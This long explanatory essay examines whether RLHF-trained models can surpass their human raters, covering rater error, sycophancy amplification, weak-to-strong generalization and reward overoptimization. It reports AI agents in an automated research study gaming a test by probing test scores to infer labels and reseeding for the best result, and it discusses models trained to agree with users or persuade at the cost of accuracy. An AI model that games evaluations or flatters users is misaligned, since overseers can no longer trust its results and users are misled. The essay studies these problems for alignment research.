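OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) compared OpenAI's models with physicians. Physicians wrote criteria for what a good answer should contain in each of 5,000 health conversations, and a language model checked answers against them. OpenAI then asked physicians to write the best answers they could. Without a model's answer to start from, physicians scored lower than the models. When they did have one, they improved on average on answers from OpenAI's September 2024 models, but not on answers from its April 2025 models.

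The physicians could specify what a good answer should contain, but on average the answers they wrote met those criteria no better than the newest models' answers did. This doesn't mean the models were better doctors, because physicians rarely write long chat replies as part of their work, and a list of criteria favours answers that cover many points.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) made a similar comparison across 44 occupations. OpenAI recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience, who turned their own work into tasks that took about seven hours each. For 220 of these tasks, other experts in the same occupation ranked the human's work against the models' without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour on average, so judging was much quicker than doing the work but still took considerable effort.

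The experts rated work by Claude Opus 4.1, the strongest model in the test, as good as or better than the human's in 47.6% of comparisons. In December 2025, OpenAI reported 70.9% for its newer model, GPT-5.2.

Experts grading the same GDPval work agreed with each other 71% of the time, and their preferences depended partly on appearance. GPT-5 was especially good at following instructions and calculating correctly, but it lost mainly because of formatting errors. Claude did best on formatting and slide layout, and came out ahead overall. Layout is part of the job in a client presentation, so the graders may have been right to consider it, but an overall preference can hide a trade-off between accuracy and looks. The grading was also not perfectly blind, since Grok's work sometimes included its name.

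HealthBench and GDPval show that specialists can recognise work that matches or beats a colleague's, which raters would need to do to train a model to that level. Both tested finished models whose developers had combined many kinds of training, so the results don't show how much of the models' ability came from human judgements.

### When judging is not easier

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argued in a December 2022 post, *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, that judging a solution is not always easier than producing one. He said that people who think checking is easier than finding often have NP problems in mind. But NP is by definition the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so these examples can't show that checking is easy elsewhere.

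His counterexample is the problem of whether a computer program will eventually stop. Anyone who can program can write one that stops, such as a program that prints a word and finishes. Deciding whether someone else's program will stop can be far harder, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single method gives the right answer for every program.

Hidden flaws can also make ordinary work harder to judge than to do. A programmer can keep a back door out of a payment system by not adding one. A reviewer who receives the same system from a stranger has to check every place where a back door might be, and a clever one may look like an innocent mistake. Delayed effects are hard to judge too. A patient can say after a week whether a painkiller works, but a rater comparing two prescriptions can't see what each will do to the patient's kidneys over ten years.

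Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, made the opposite case the same month in his essay *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. He argued that evaluation is easier than generation in many areas, including sport, consumer products and academic research. For example, it is much easier to tell which of two smartphones is better than to build a better one.

Wentworth's counterexample does not refute a claim about what is usually true, but the smartphone example shows where the tendency fails. A buyer notices a slow screen within seconds but may never notice that the phone sends private data to its manufacturer.

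Raters can avoid some of these problems by only rewarding work they can check. If a programmer claims that a program will stop within a million steps, a rater can run it for that long and see. A reviewer can reject any code too complicated to follow. But raters will then also reject good work when nobody can show that it is good. AlphaGo's move 37 would have failed such a test, because the expert commentators could not see its value when AlphaGo played it.

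RLHF depends on whether the raters can tell better from worse among the outputs that the model currently produces. How hard judging is compared with doing matters less than this dispute suggests. Checking a 300-page mathematical proof is easier than finding one, but most people can't do either. Conversely, if a task is harder to judge than to do but its bad outputs are easy to spot, raters could still improve a poor model up to a point. As the model improves, the obvious mistakes disappear, and the raters may not be able to see the differences that remain.

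### When the audience's reaction is the goal

In some tasks, such as persuasion, the audience's reaction is the measure of success. A listener only has to report honestly what they think before and after the conversation, and needs no skill at persuading others.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of human persuaders. Participants in the main experiment rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers measured each persuader's effect against a chat about a neutral topic. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the proposals themselves and did about eight hours of paid research, and the best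 performers could win up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Average shift in agreement | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| The top tenth in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The coaching let the debaters practise against the AI, see which of their own conversations had changed people's minds, and read what the AI would have written at any point. They wrote longer messages with more factual claims, but the improvement in their persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance.

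A large part of the difference seems to have been speed. In the main experiment, the debaters averaged 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds to write each one, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The debaters knew what worked but could not write as much as the AI in the time they had.

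In a separate experiment, the AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations to Save the Children.

Hackenburg and colleagues instructed general-purpose models, including versions of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, to persuade by providing information. These results therefore do not show that training on listeners' reactions made the AI superhuman.

Their 2025 study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, did include models trained specifically for persuasion. One method trained a reward model to predict how far a reply would shift the listener's opinion, then used it to choose, from several candidate replies, the one with the largest predicted shift. Specialised training raised persuasiveness by up to 51%, and instructions alone by up to 27%. According to the summary in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*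 (2026), the number of facts in the replies mattered most, more than the size of the model or how well it tailored its arguments to the listener.

Where these methods made the models more persuasive, they also tended to make the models' claims less accurate. The change in listeners' opinions correctly measured persuasion, but not whether the claims that persuaded them were true.

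## Random mistakes and shared mistakes

Raters who are often wrong can still train a policy that is usually right if they make different mistakes. Developers fit a reward model to many people's choices, so one rater's mistake can cancel out another's. When most raters err in the same direction, their mistakes do not cancel out, and the trained policy may repeat them more consistently than the raters did.

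### How errors cancel

Suppose one of two outputs is better, and each rater independently picks it 70% of the time. With enough of these choices, the Bradley–Terry formula scores the better output ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85 higher than the other. A policy that maximises the score then gives the better output every time, even though each rater is wrong 30% of the time. Voting has a similar effect, since the majority of five such raters is right about 84% of the time, and the majority of 25 about 98%.

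Now suppose the worse output contains something that misleads most people, such as a confident false claim, and each rater is right only 40% of the time. The score difference becomes ln(0.4/0.6) = −0.41, so the policy always gives the worse output. A majority of 25 raters is right about 15% of the time, and a larger panel would be right less often.

A KL penalty softens both results. If the starting model gives the two outputs equally often, the formula for the best policy yields these figures:

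| Each rater is right | Score difference | Policy is right, β = 1 | Policy is right, β = 0.25 | Policy is right, no KL penalty | Majority of 25 is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | +0.85 | 70% | 97% | 100% | 98% |
| 40% | −0.41 | 40% | 16% | 0% | 15% |

With β = 1, the policy is right exactly as often as a single rater. A smaller β exaggerates whichever way the raters lean.

Real training data contains both kinds of comparison. Suppose each rater is right 70% of the time on 80% of the pairs, and 40% of the time on the other 20%, which are misleading. Each rater is then right 64% of the time overall. A policy that maximises the score is right on 80% of the pairs, so it is more accurate than any rater, but it is wrong on every misleading pair.

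This works only if the raters' errors are independent. If 25 raters always vote the same way, their majority is no more accurate than any one of them. More than half of the raters' choices also have to be right on each kind of comparison, not just overall, as the misleading pairs show.

The developers also need enough data, and they rarely collect it by asking 25 people the same question. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per comparison, to cover as many comparisons as possible. The reward model therefore has to pool labels from similar comparisons, which only works if it can represent what the raters responded to. If raters reward genuine references and the reward model cannot distinguish them from invented ones, it may learn to reward any references.

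### Chess models that outplayed their teachers

A model trained on human chess games can surpass the players in this way. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on the written moves of human games from the website Lichess. They used only games between players rated at most 1,000, 1,300 or 1,500, depending on the model. The models learned to predict the next move without being given the board position or the players' ratings. The researchers then rated each model by having it play 300 games against the chess program Stockfish.

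The results depended on temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a model favors its most probable moves. At temperature 1, a model that gives a move a 40% probability plays it 40% of the time. Near zero, the model almost always plays the most probable move. At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1,000 and 1,300 both played at a rating of around 1,500. The model capped at 1,500 did not surpass its cap.

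Zhang and colleagues prove that, in an idealised version of this setting, a model at temperature 1 cannot surpass the best player it learned from. It plays like a player drawn at random from the pool, so its average result is the average of theirs. At a low temperature, it plays the most popular move, which amounts to a vote among the players. By the same arithmetic as in the table above, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.25 turns a 70% preference between two moves into a 97% preference.

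Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. A weak player may make sensible moves for most of a game, then blunder. If different players blunder in different places, the sensible move is still the most popular one in each position. The researchers suggest that a 1,000-rated player resembles a 1,500-rated player who makes random errors, but that a 1,500-rated player does not resemble a 2,000-rated player who makes random errors. In common positions, moves varied less in the games capped at 1,500 than in the other datasets. This fits the explanation, though three datasets are not much evidence for it.

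These models learned by imitation, not RLHF. Nobody judged their moves, so the experiment doesn't show how well chess players recognise good moves. It does show that a model can outperform every player it learned from by pooling their choices, and a reward model pools choices too. Zhang and colleagues caution that their models only removed errors, and that they found no evidence the models could devise solutions beyond a human expert. Changing the sampling temperature can't make a brilliant move that nearly every player overlooks more likely than the popular ones.

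When a question has many possible answers, the right one can be the most common without having a majority. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) simulated 100 experts who each knew 20% of a set of invented facts and had random false beliefs about the rest. A language model trained on their writing answered more than 80% of the questions correctly, because the wrong answers were scattered and the right one was usually the most common. When raters choose between two outputs, there is only one wrong choice, so the right one needs more than half the votes. Abreu and colleagues also note that real non-experts often share misconceptions, which makes a simple vote unreliable.

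### How often raters agree

Several projects have measured how often two people make the same choice. Besides the work on summaries and instructions, they include *HREF* (2024), a test of how well models follow instructions, and *RMB* (2024), a test of reward models.

| Who compared the outputs | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues: contractors who produced the training data | 73% |
| The same project: contractors who did not | 77% |
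| Stiennon and colleagues: hired raters, on the training data | 72% |
| The same project: researchers, after discussing the comparisons | about 95% |
| *HREF*: screened raters with degrees | 67% |
| *RMB*: students judging helpfulness | 70% |
| *RMB*: students judging harmlessness | 86% |

If two raters err independently and are equally accurate on every pair, 73% agreement means that each is right either about 84% of the time or about 16% of the time. Agreement measures consistency, so raters who share a misconception will still agree. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of human feedback on generated text, points out that even unanimous raters may all be mistaken.

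Stiennon and colleagues also tried voting. A single rater agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the most common choice of three raters agreed with them 77% of the time. If the researchers had always been right and the raters had erred independently at the same rate on every pair, the vote would have agreed with the researchers 81% of the time. Shared errors, pairs of similar quality and the researchers' own mistakes may each explain some of the shortfall.

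Some datasets have much higher reported agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports a weighted kappa of 0.89 across 40,476 comparisons. Data cleaning affects these figures. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), kappa for helpfulness ratings rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after several quality measures, including collecting up to five ratings per reply and keeping the three that agreed most. Dropping the outlying ratings raises agreement whether those raters were careless or noticed an error the others missed.

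### Mistakes that raters share

Confident writing makes people miss factual errors. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) used hidden instructions to make models write in an assertive or a cautious tone. Crowdworkers marked the errors in the replies, and the researchers carefully checked 300 examples for each type of error. The crowdworkers missed some factual errors overall, and missed more in assertive replies. They also reported more factual errors in cautious replies than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer in the cautious replies.

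A separate group rated overall quality, and their ratings correlated at 0.68 with how assertive the replies seemed, though this doesn't show which caused the other. But factual errors lowered the quality scores far less than refusals to answer did, so a reward model fitted to such scores would reward accuracy only weakly.

The evidence on length is more mixed. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects earlier findings that raters choose longer replies more often, and that RLHF greatly amplifies even a slight preference for length. In *Cheems* (2025), a project on Chinese reward models, raters tended to favour the longer reply when the difference was moderate and the shorter one when it was large, though neither tendency was strong. A longer reply may also be better. According to *Reward Bias Substitution*, two methods of removing the length bias made reward models less accurate overall and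 more than doubled their failures on prompts where raters preferred the longer reply.

Raters also seem to like headings, lists and other structure, but reward models can have biases that their raters lack. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared people's choices with those of four reward models on replies altered to have a particular feature. The reward models came closest to people on structure, where they differed by about 15%. They differed by more than 50% on vague replies and replies full of jargon.

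Sycophancy, or agreeing with users when they are wrong, has been studied the most. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) analysed 15,000 comparisons from a dataset published by the AI company Anthropic. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which reply raters chose, though no single feature changed the probability by more than about 6%. Raters also favoured truthful replies. In a second experiment, crowdworkers without internet access chose between a reply that corrected a misconception and one that argued persuasively for it. They usually preferred the correction, but less often for harder misconceptions.

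More recent work finds that raters' preference for replies that agree with the user is weaker and less uniform than many researchers had assumed. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to score how far replies agreed with the user in three preference datasets. Ties were the most common result. In the remaining pairs, raters preferred the reply that agreed more with the user 59% of the time in both Anthropic's dataset and Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on replies, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment, which recruited raters in five countries to study differences in values.

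Much of this lean was justified because the user was right. But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23 percentage points, while Community Alignment raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Whether raters share this error therefore depends partly on who they are and what the developers ask them to do. Even a 59% lean may cause problems, because if a reward model learns to reward agreement without learning when it is justified, optimisation can turn a modest tendency into a consistent one.

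In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when this happens for users who state a false belief. For each pair of an agreeing and a correcting reply, they take the log-odds that raters choose the agreeing one, the quantity that was 0.85 and −0.41 in the worked example. If the average of these log-odds is above zero, the reward favours agreement on average, and light training makes the policy agree more often. The analysis assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can fit them exactly, so more data of the same kind cannot change this result.

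The average log-odds depends on how strongly raters favour or reject agreement, as well as how often. Suppose a model gives ten different agreeing replies equally often. Raters choose nine of them over a correction 55% of the time, but choose the tenth, which is absurd, only 5% of the time. The average log-odds is −0.11, so light training reduces agreement even though raters slightly favour nine of the ten replies. Heavy training would increase agreement, because those nine replies score higher than the correction.

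Shapira and colleagues then used public reward models to score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each factual question in a set. For roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. Selecting the top-scoring reply from larger samples made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others, as the theory predicts.

Instructions to raters may help. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), the developers told raters to focus on substance. Only 5.9% of their written reasons mentioned style, and 1.4% mentioned factors related to sycophancy. However, people do not always know what influenced them, so these reasons may understate the influence of both.

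### Different values are not noise

RLHF usually treats disagreement between raters as noise around one fixed preference. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) questions this assumption. Suppose two summaries are equally accurate, but 70% of raters prefer the short one and 30% prefer the detailed one. The score difference is again 0.85, and a policy that maximises the score always gives the short summary, but this time no rater has made a mistake. Adding more raters would give a more precise estimate of the split, but the policy would still give 30% of people the summary they didn't want.

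Asking each rater to repeat the comparison would help separate the two cases. Someone who slipped at random would often choose differently the second time, while someone who wants detail would choose the detailed summary again. A dataset with one label per comparison cannot show the difference.

Both kinds of disagreement occur in practice. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated in PRISM, a dataset with participants from 75 countries. The typical participant gave scores at least 15 points apart on more than half of these pairs. Because the prompts were not identical, some of the differences may have been deliberate. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) classified disagreements in two other datasets by hand. Many were about taste, the preferred length or layout, or whether and how a model should refuse a request.

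Statisticians can adjust for careless raters. Liu, Shi and Sun describe models that multiply the score difference in the Bradley–Terry formula by a reliability number for each rater. A rater with a number near zero chooses almost at random and has little influence on the fitted scores. But these models assume that everyone is trying to report the same ranking, so they may treat someone with unusual values as unreliable.

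If people want different things, the developers first have to decide whose preferences to estimate. Liu, Shi and Sun say the target could be an average over everyone, the preferences of a particular group, or those of each individual. In the summary example, a policy trained on the average always gives the short version, while a personalised one could give each reader the length they prefer.

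## What a model can add to the labels it is given

The language model inside a reward model may already distinguish true statements from false ones, or working code from broken code. If so, the raters' labels would only need to show which distinction matters, and the reward model might apply it more accurately than the raters did. This possibility weakens the argument for a ceiling, which depends on the reward model learning about quality only from its raters.

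### Labels from a two-word rule

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this with very crude labels. They labelled a film review positive if it used "incredible" more often than "horrible", negative if it used "horrible" more often, and left the rest unlabelled. They trained a simple classifier on the labelled reviews. Its input was a numerical summary of each review from SentenceBERT, a language model that gives texts with similar meanings similar numbers.

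On the reviews that the rule had skipped, the classifier misjudged 16% of the negative ones and 29% of the positive ones in the worst of five runs, whereas guessing would have misjudged half. A classifier that only counted words could have fitted the training labels perfectly by learning just "incredible" and "horrible", but it would then have had to guess on these reviews. SentenceBERT already represented whether a review was favourable, so labels based on those two words were enough to train the classifier to recognise it.

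### Small models in place of raters

Researchers at OpenAI wanted to know what will happen when people supervise models that are better than they are. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), they used small language models in place of the people. Each experiment had three steps:

1. Train a small model on correct labels. This is the supervisor.
2. Have the supervisor label new examples, mistakes included, and train a larger model on those labels. This is the student.
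3. Train another copy of the larger model on correct labels, to find out how well it can do. This is the ceiling.

The main measure is the performance gap recovered:

(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

A student scores 0 if it only matches its supervisor and 1 if it does as well as it would have by learning from correct labels.

In one experiment, the supervisor was AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012 that classified 56.6% of photographs correctly. The student used DINO, a newer model that had learned from images without any labels. The student reached 64.2% after training on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% after training on correct ones, so the gap recovered was (64.2 − 56.6) / (74.9 − 56.6), or about 42%. A student using a weaker version of DINO reached 60.7% with AlexNet's labels and 63.7% with correct ones, so it recovered more of its gap, 58%, although it was less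 accurate.

### Language tasks, chess and preferences

The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family. The largest had about ten million times as much pretraining computation as the smallest. The tasks were 22 language datasets converted into yes-or-no questions, such as whether an answer to a science question was correct. Students almost always outperformed their supervisors. They recovered more than 20% of the gap even when the supervisor was tiny, and the largest students often recovered more than half.

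The largest models seem to have learned much of this already. On many of the tasks, showing them five correct examples in the prompt worked about as well as training them on correct labels. Five examples are too few to teach a model much science, so they probably helped by showing it what the question was.

On chess puzzles, where the model had to name the best move, students recovered over 40% of the gap when the supervisor was only slightly smaller, but almost none of it when the supervisor was one of the smallest models. Some students with very weak supervisors chose worse moves than they had before this training. Training in stages, with each model labelling puzzles for a slightly larger one, improved the results. The same approach helped only a little on the language tasks and not at all with preferences.

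The experiment closest to RLHF used the human comparisons behind ChatGPT's reward models. A small reward model learned from half of the comparisons and labelled the other half, and a larger model learned from those labels. The larger model usually closed only about 10% of the accuracy gap between the small model and a large model trained directly on the human comparisons. It almost never closed more than 20%, even when the small model was close to it in size. First training the larger model on the text of the replies, without the raters' preferences, raised the share of the gap it closed by 10 to 20 percentage points.

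Burns and colleagues leave open why preferences were so much harder. One possible reason is that ordinary text contains a lot of information about whether an answer is right, but much less about which of two decent replies a contractor would choose.

This experiment measured how well a student could make up for labels that were worse than the raters' own. Even a perfect score would not have shown a reward model surpassing its raters, because the "correct" label was the human choice and the ceiling was therefore a model trained directly on human choices. The researchers also did not train a policy on any of these reward models, so they could not see whether the scores would hold up under optimisation.

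The language and image results contradict the premise that all the information comes from the labeler. But the student's prior knowledge helped much less when the task was to predict preferences, as a reward model does.

### Letting the student disagree

Burns and colleagues got much better results on the language tasks by training the student partly on its own answers. They called this an auxiliary confidence loss. For each question, the student's training target became:

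(1 − α) × supervisor's label + α × student's own answer

The method rounds the student's answer to 0 or 1, and the weight α starts at zero and rises to 0.75 for the largest students. Suppose the supervisor gives an answer a 30% probability of being correct, but the student's answer rounds to 1. At α = 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or about 0.83. The student therefore learns to answer yes, even though the supervisor gave a probability below 50%.

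With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this method raised the median share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. For smaller students, it did slightly worse than ordinary training. The method makes the student more confident in its own opinions, right or wrong, so it helps only if the student is usually right when it disagrees with the supervisor. Developers also need to know roughly how often each answer is correct, because the rounding assumes that half of the answers in each batch are yes.

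### When the student copies mistakes

How much a student improves on its labels depends on the kind of mistakes in them as well as the number. Burns and colleagues made several sets of labels with the same accuracy but different mistakes. Students were much more accurate than labels with random mistakes, which largely cancel out, but they often copied mistakes that followed an easy pattern. In an extreme test, the researchers added a sentence stating the supervisor's opinion to every question, so the student could just repeat it. The average share of the gap recovered fell from about 20% to almost zero. With the confidence loss, it fell from about 80% to 5%.

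Lang and colleagues offer an explanation for this. A student tends to correct a mistake if copying it would lead to other mistakes. Suppose a reviewer loved a film but called its villain "horrible", so the two-word rule labels the review negative. The rule might label a close paraphrase positive because the paraphrase says "incredible" instead. A student that sees the two reviews as nearly identical has to treat them alike. It fits the labels best by giving all similar reviews the label most of them have, which corrects the mistake if most are labeled correctly and copies it if most are labeled wrong.

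They measured how closely the mislabelled reviews were connected to correctly labelled ones in this way, and used the result to calculate a limit on the student's error:

| True opinion | Strength of connection | Rule's error | Calculated limit on student's error | Student's actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 11% | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 0.50 | 33% | 37% | 35% |

The student corrected most of the rule's mistakes on negative reviews but did slightly worse than the rule on positive ones. The calculation had guaranteed an improvement only for negative reviews. This test covered one rule on one dataset, but it shows that a student can improve on its supervisor in some cases but not others.

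Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a related result for models that predict a number. Under their assumptions, the student's error is at most the supervisor's error minus the disagreement that remains between the two after training, all measured as average squared differences. For example, if the supervisor's error is 10 and the remaining disagreement is 4, the student's error is at most 6.

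The proof is geometric. Training picks the function closest to the supervisor's labels from all those the student can represent. If those functions include the true one and every mixture of any two of them, the function picked is closer to the truth than the labels were. But the proof guarantees no improvement for a student that can reproduce the labels exactly, because that student ends up agreeing with them completely. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) extends the result to classification.

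Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes, even though larger models can fit more complicated patterns and might be expected to copy more. But when the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy on preferences often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, found a similar pattern in a mathematical analysis of small neural networks. With plenty of data, the student corrects wrong labels early in training, but further training can undo this. Developers without correct labels would find it hard to know when to stop training.

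### Copying people may be easier

Burns and colleagues warn that their results may overstate how well human supervision would work. Their students had little practice at predicting what a smaller model would say, whereas pretraining on human text teaches a model a great deal about what people say and think, including their misconceptions. It might therefore be easier for a future model to learn what a rater would approve of than what is true. For example, if raters tend to trust confident replies, a model already trained on how people react to confidence could learn that preference very accurately.

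The other difference is that the students' pretraining data probably contained material much like the tests, including questions and answers written by capable people. If a model's knowledge went beyond what people have written, its pretraining data would contain no such examples, and that knowledge might be harder to bring out. The image experiment partly eases this worry, because DINO was pretrained without labels and its students still recovered about half of the gap.

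### Correct labels on easier problems

Raters can often judge easy work correctly even when they cannot judge hard work. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) asked whether a model could learn from the easy cases to judge the hard ones. They trained an evaluator on labelled solutions to competition mathematics problems at difficulty levels 1 to 3 out of 5, then used it to score solutions to problems at levels 4 and 5. The labels were correct, so the experiment tests whether good judgement carries over to harder problems, not whether a model can overcome wrong labels.

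The evaluator worked well for choosing among many attempts. A 34-billion-parameter model generated 1,024 solutions per problem, and a vote weighted by the evaluator's scores reached 52.5% accuracy. Without an evaluator, models of the same size that also learned only from easy problems reached at most 46.0% by majority vote, though they generated only 256 solutions per problem. Weighting the votes helped more on hard problems than on easy ones.

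Results were similar in programming. An evaluator trained on introductory exercises chose the best of 16 programs for each problem. This raised the share of interview-level problems solved from 3.3% with a single attempt to 10.7%, and the number of competition problems solved from 0 to 3 out of 100.

Sun and colleagues also used the evaluator as a reward for reinforcement learning. These are the results for a model with 7 billion parameters, when people had labelled the individual steps of the solutions used to train the evaluator:

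| Training | Easy problems solved | Hard problems solved | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 28.2% | 12.2% | 19.8% |
| Easy problems, rewarded for correct final answers | 42.0% | 14.1% | 27.4% |
| All problems, with the evaluator's scores added | 45.4% | 14.9% | 29.4% |

Most of the improvement was on easy problems. The share of hard problems solved rose from 12.2% to 14.9%, which is about seven more of the roughly 260 in the test. Adding the evaluator and the hard training problems accounts for only about two of those seven.

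The paper's best model of this size solved 34.0% of all the problems, slightly more than the 33.0% solved by an earlier model trained on every level. But an automated method based on final answers produced the step labels behind that result, so it is weak evidence about human judgement.

Burns and colleagues also tried training on easy examples with correct labels. Chess models that learned from easy puzzles improved on average, but on the hardest puzzles they did no better than before, and sometimes slightly worse. These models learned to choose moves rather than evaluate them. That fits Sun and colleagues' finding that the ability to judge carries over to harder problems better than the ability to solve them.

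### AI agents looking for better methods

Later work has tried to get more out of weak labels. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses a classifier to estimate whether the strong model already knows an answer. A classifier trained on only one set of science questions still worked to some extent on other subjects and on harder questions. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) presents a way to get cleaner training examples from the weak model and reports consistent improvements over earlier methods.

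*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) gave AI agents the task of finding better methods. It used two open models from Alibaba, with 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters, and the main task was again to predict which of two chat replies people preferred. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods, the best of which recovered 23% of the gap. That low figure suggests that the difficulty with preferences was not specific to OpenAI's models or data.

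Nine copies of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, proposing methods, running experiments and sharing their findings. Their best method recovered 97% of the gap, and the search cost about $18,000.

One of the agents' methods, which recovered 93%, comes close to using the weak labels only to identify which of two groups of replies is better. It finds the groups without labels, by searching the strong model's internal activity for a pattern that divides the replies in two. The pattern does not show which group is better, so the method chooses the group that the weak labels favor more often. It then trains the model on the weak labels, giving most weight to examples where they agree with the pattern. Finally, it adjusts the model to make its choices confident and consistent when the two replies swap places.

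The 97% figure probably overstates the progress. The agents could submit predictions for the test data as often as they liked and see their score each time. Some retrained with many random starting points and kept whichever result scored highest. Others changed one prediction at a time to work out the correct label from the change in score. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the researchers disqualified entries when they detected cheating, but repeated access to the test scores could still have favoured methods that happened to suit that data.

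Results on other tasks are better evidence. The researchers applied the agents' best method to mathematics and programming, changing only its settings, and it recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in programming. The second-best method recovered 75% in mathematics but made the results worse in programming, where the strong model's own initial predictions were much less accurate.

Wen and colleagues also tried one of the agents' more successful methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, using Anthropic's own data on which replies people found helpful. The score rose by only 0.5 points, which could have been chance. The method uses the strong model's initial preferences to correct the weak labels, and here those preferences were too slight to correct much. The researchers had asked the model to choose between the replies immediately, and suspect that letting it reason first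 would have brought out more of its knowledge.

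## When outputs look better than they are

RLHF can reward the wrong output because the reward model predicts the raters' choices badly or because the raters themselves choose the worse output. For example, a reward model may give a high score to a ten-page reply to "What time is it in Tokyo?", which no rater would want, if the comparisons included no such replies. Even a reward model that predicts the raters' choices perfectly will reward the worse output when the raters prefer it, for example because they can't tell a genuine court ruling from an invented one.

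More comparisons can narrow the gap between the reward model and the raters, but not the gap between the raters and true quality, because the new labels contain the same mistakes as the old ones. Either gap can lead to overoptimisation, in which further training raises the score while true quality falls.

### Training against an imperfect reward model

To find out when further training starts to do harm, researchers would need a huge number of human judgements at every stage. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead replaced the human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's earlier work on following instructions, and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies. The researchers trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of these pairs, optimised a policy against each one, and scored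 the results with the gold model.

They optimised in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy unchanged, draws n replies and keeps the one that the small reward model scores highest. In both cases, they measured how far the output had moved from the starting model by d, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing from 1,000 replies gives a divergence of about 5.9 and a d of about 2.4.

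Two simple formulas fitted the gold scores well:

best-of-n sampling: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × ln d)

The starting model's average score counts as zero, and one unit is one standard deviation of the gold scores. A larger α makes the score rise faster at first, and a larger β makes it turn down sooner. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β, where it reaches α²/4β. The table works this out for α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, values chosen only for illustration:

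| Replies to choose from | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.72 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.76 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 0.65 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.53 |

On this curve, the top-scoring reply out of 60,000 is hardly better than the top-scoring reply out of four. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 replies. They then tested it with 60,000, and it predicted the new results well.

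One of their test questions was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 replies, the small reward model gave its highest score to "A sponge". Out of 100, it picked a reply about a tornado, and out of 30,000, one about a pothole. The small model's score for its top reply rose from 0.23 to 0.90 and then 0.95, while the gold model's score for the same reply went from 0.48 to −0.34 and then 0.55. Scores for a single question are erratic, and the trend is clear only in averages over many questions. The gold model also makes mistakes, since it scored the pothole above the sponge, but the experiment treats its scores as the truth.

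### Why the score turns down

Random error in the reward model would not by itself make the gold score fall. Suppose the small model's score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise follow bell curves of equal width. On average, half of any increase in the small model's score is then noise, so the gold score rises half as fast as the small model's score, but it keeps rising.

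Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to replies unlike any the reward model learned from. If longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model may learn that length is good and keep rewarding it after extra words stop helping. Gao and colleagues had seen policies in other experiments give very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

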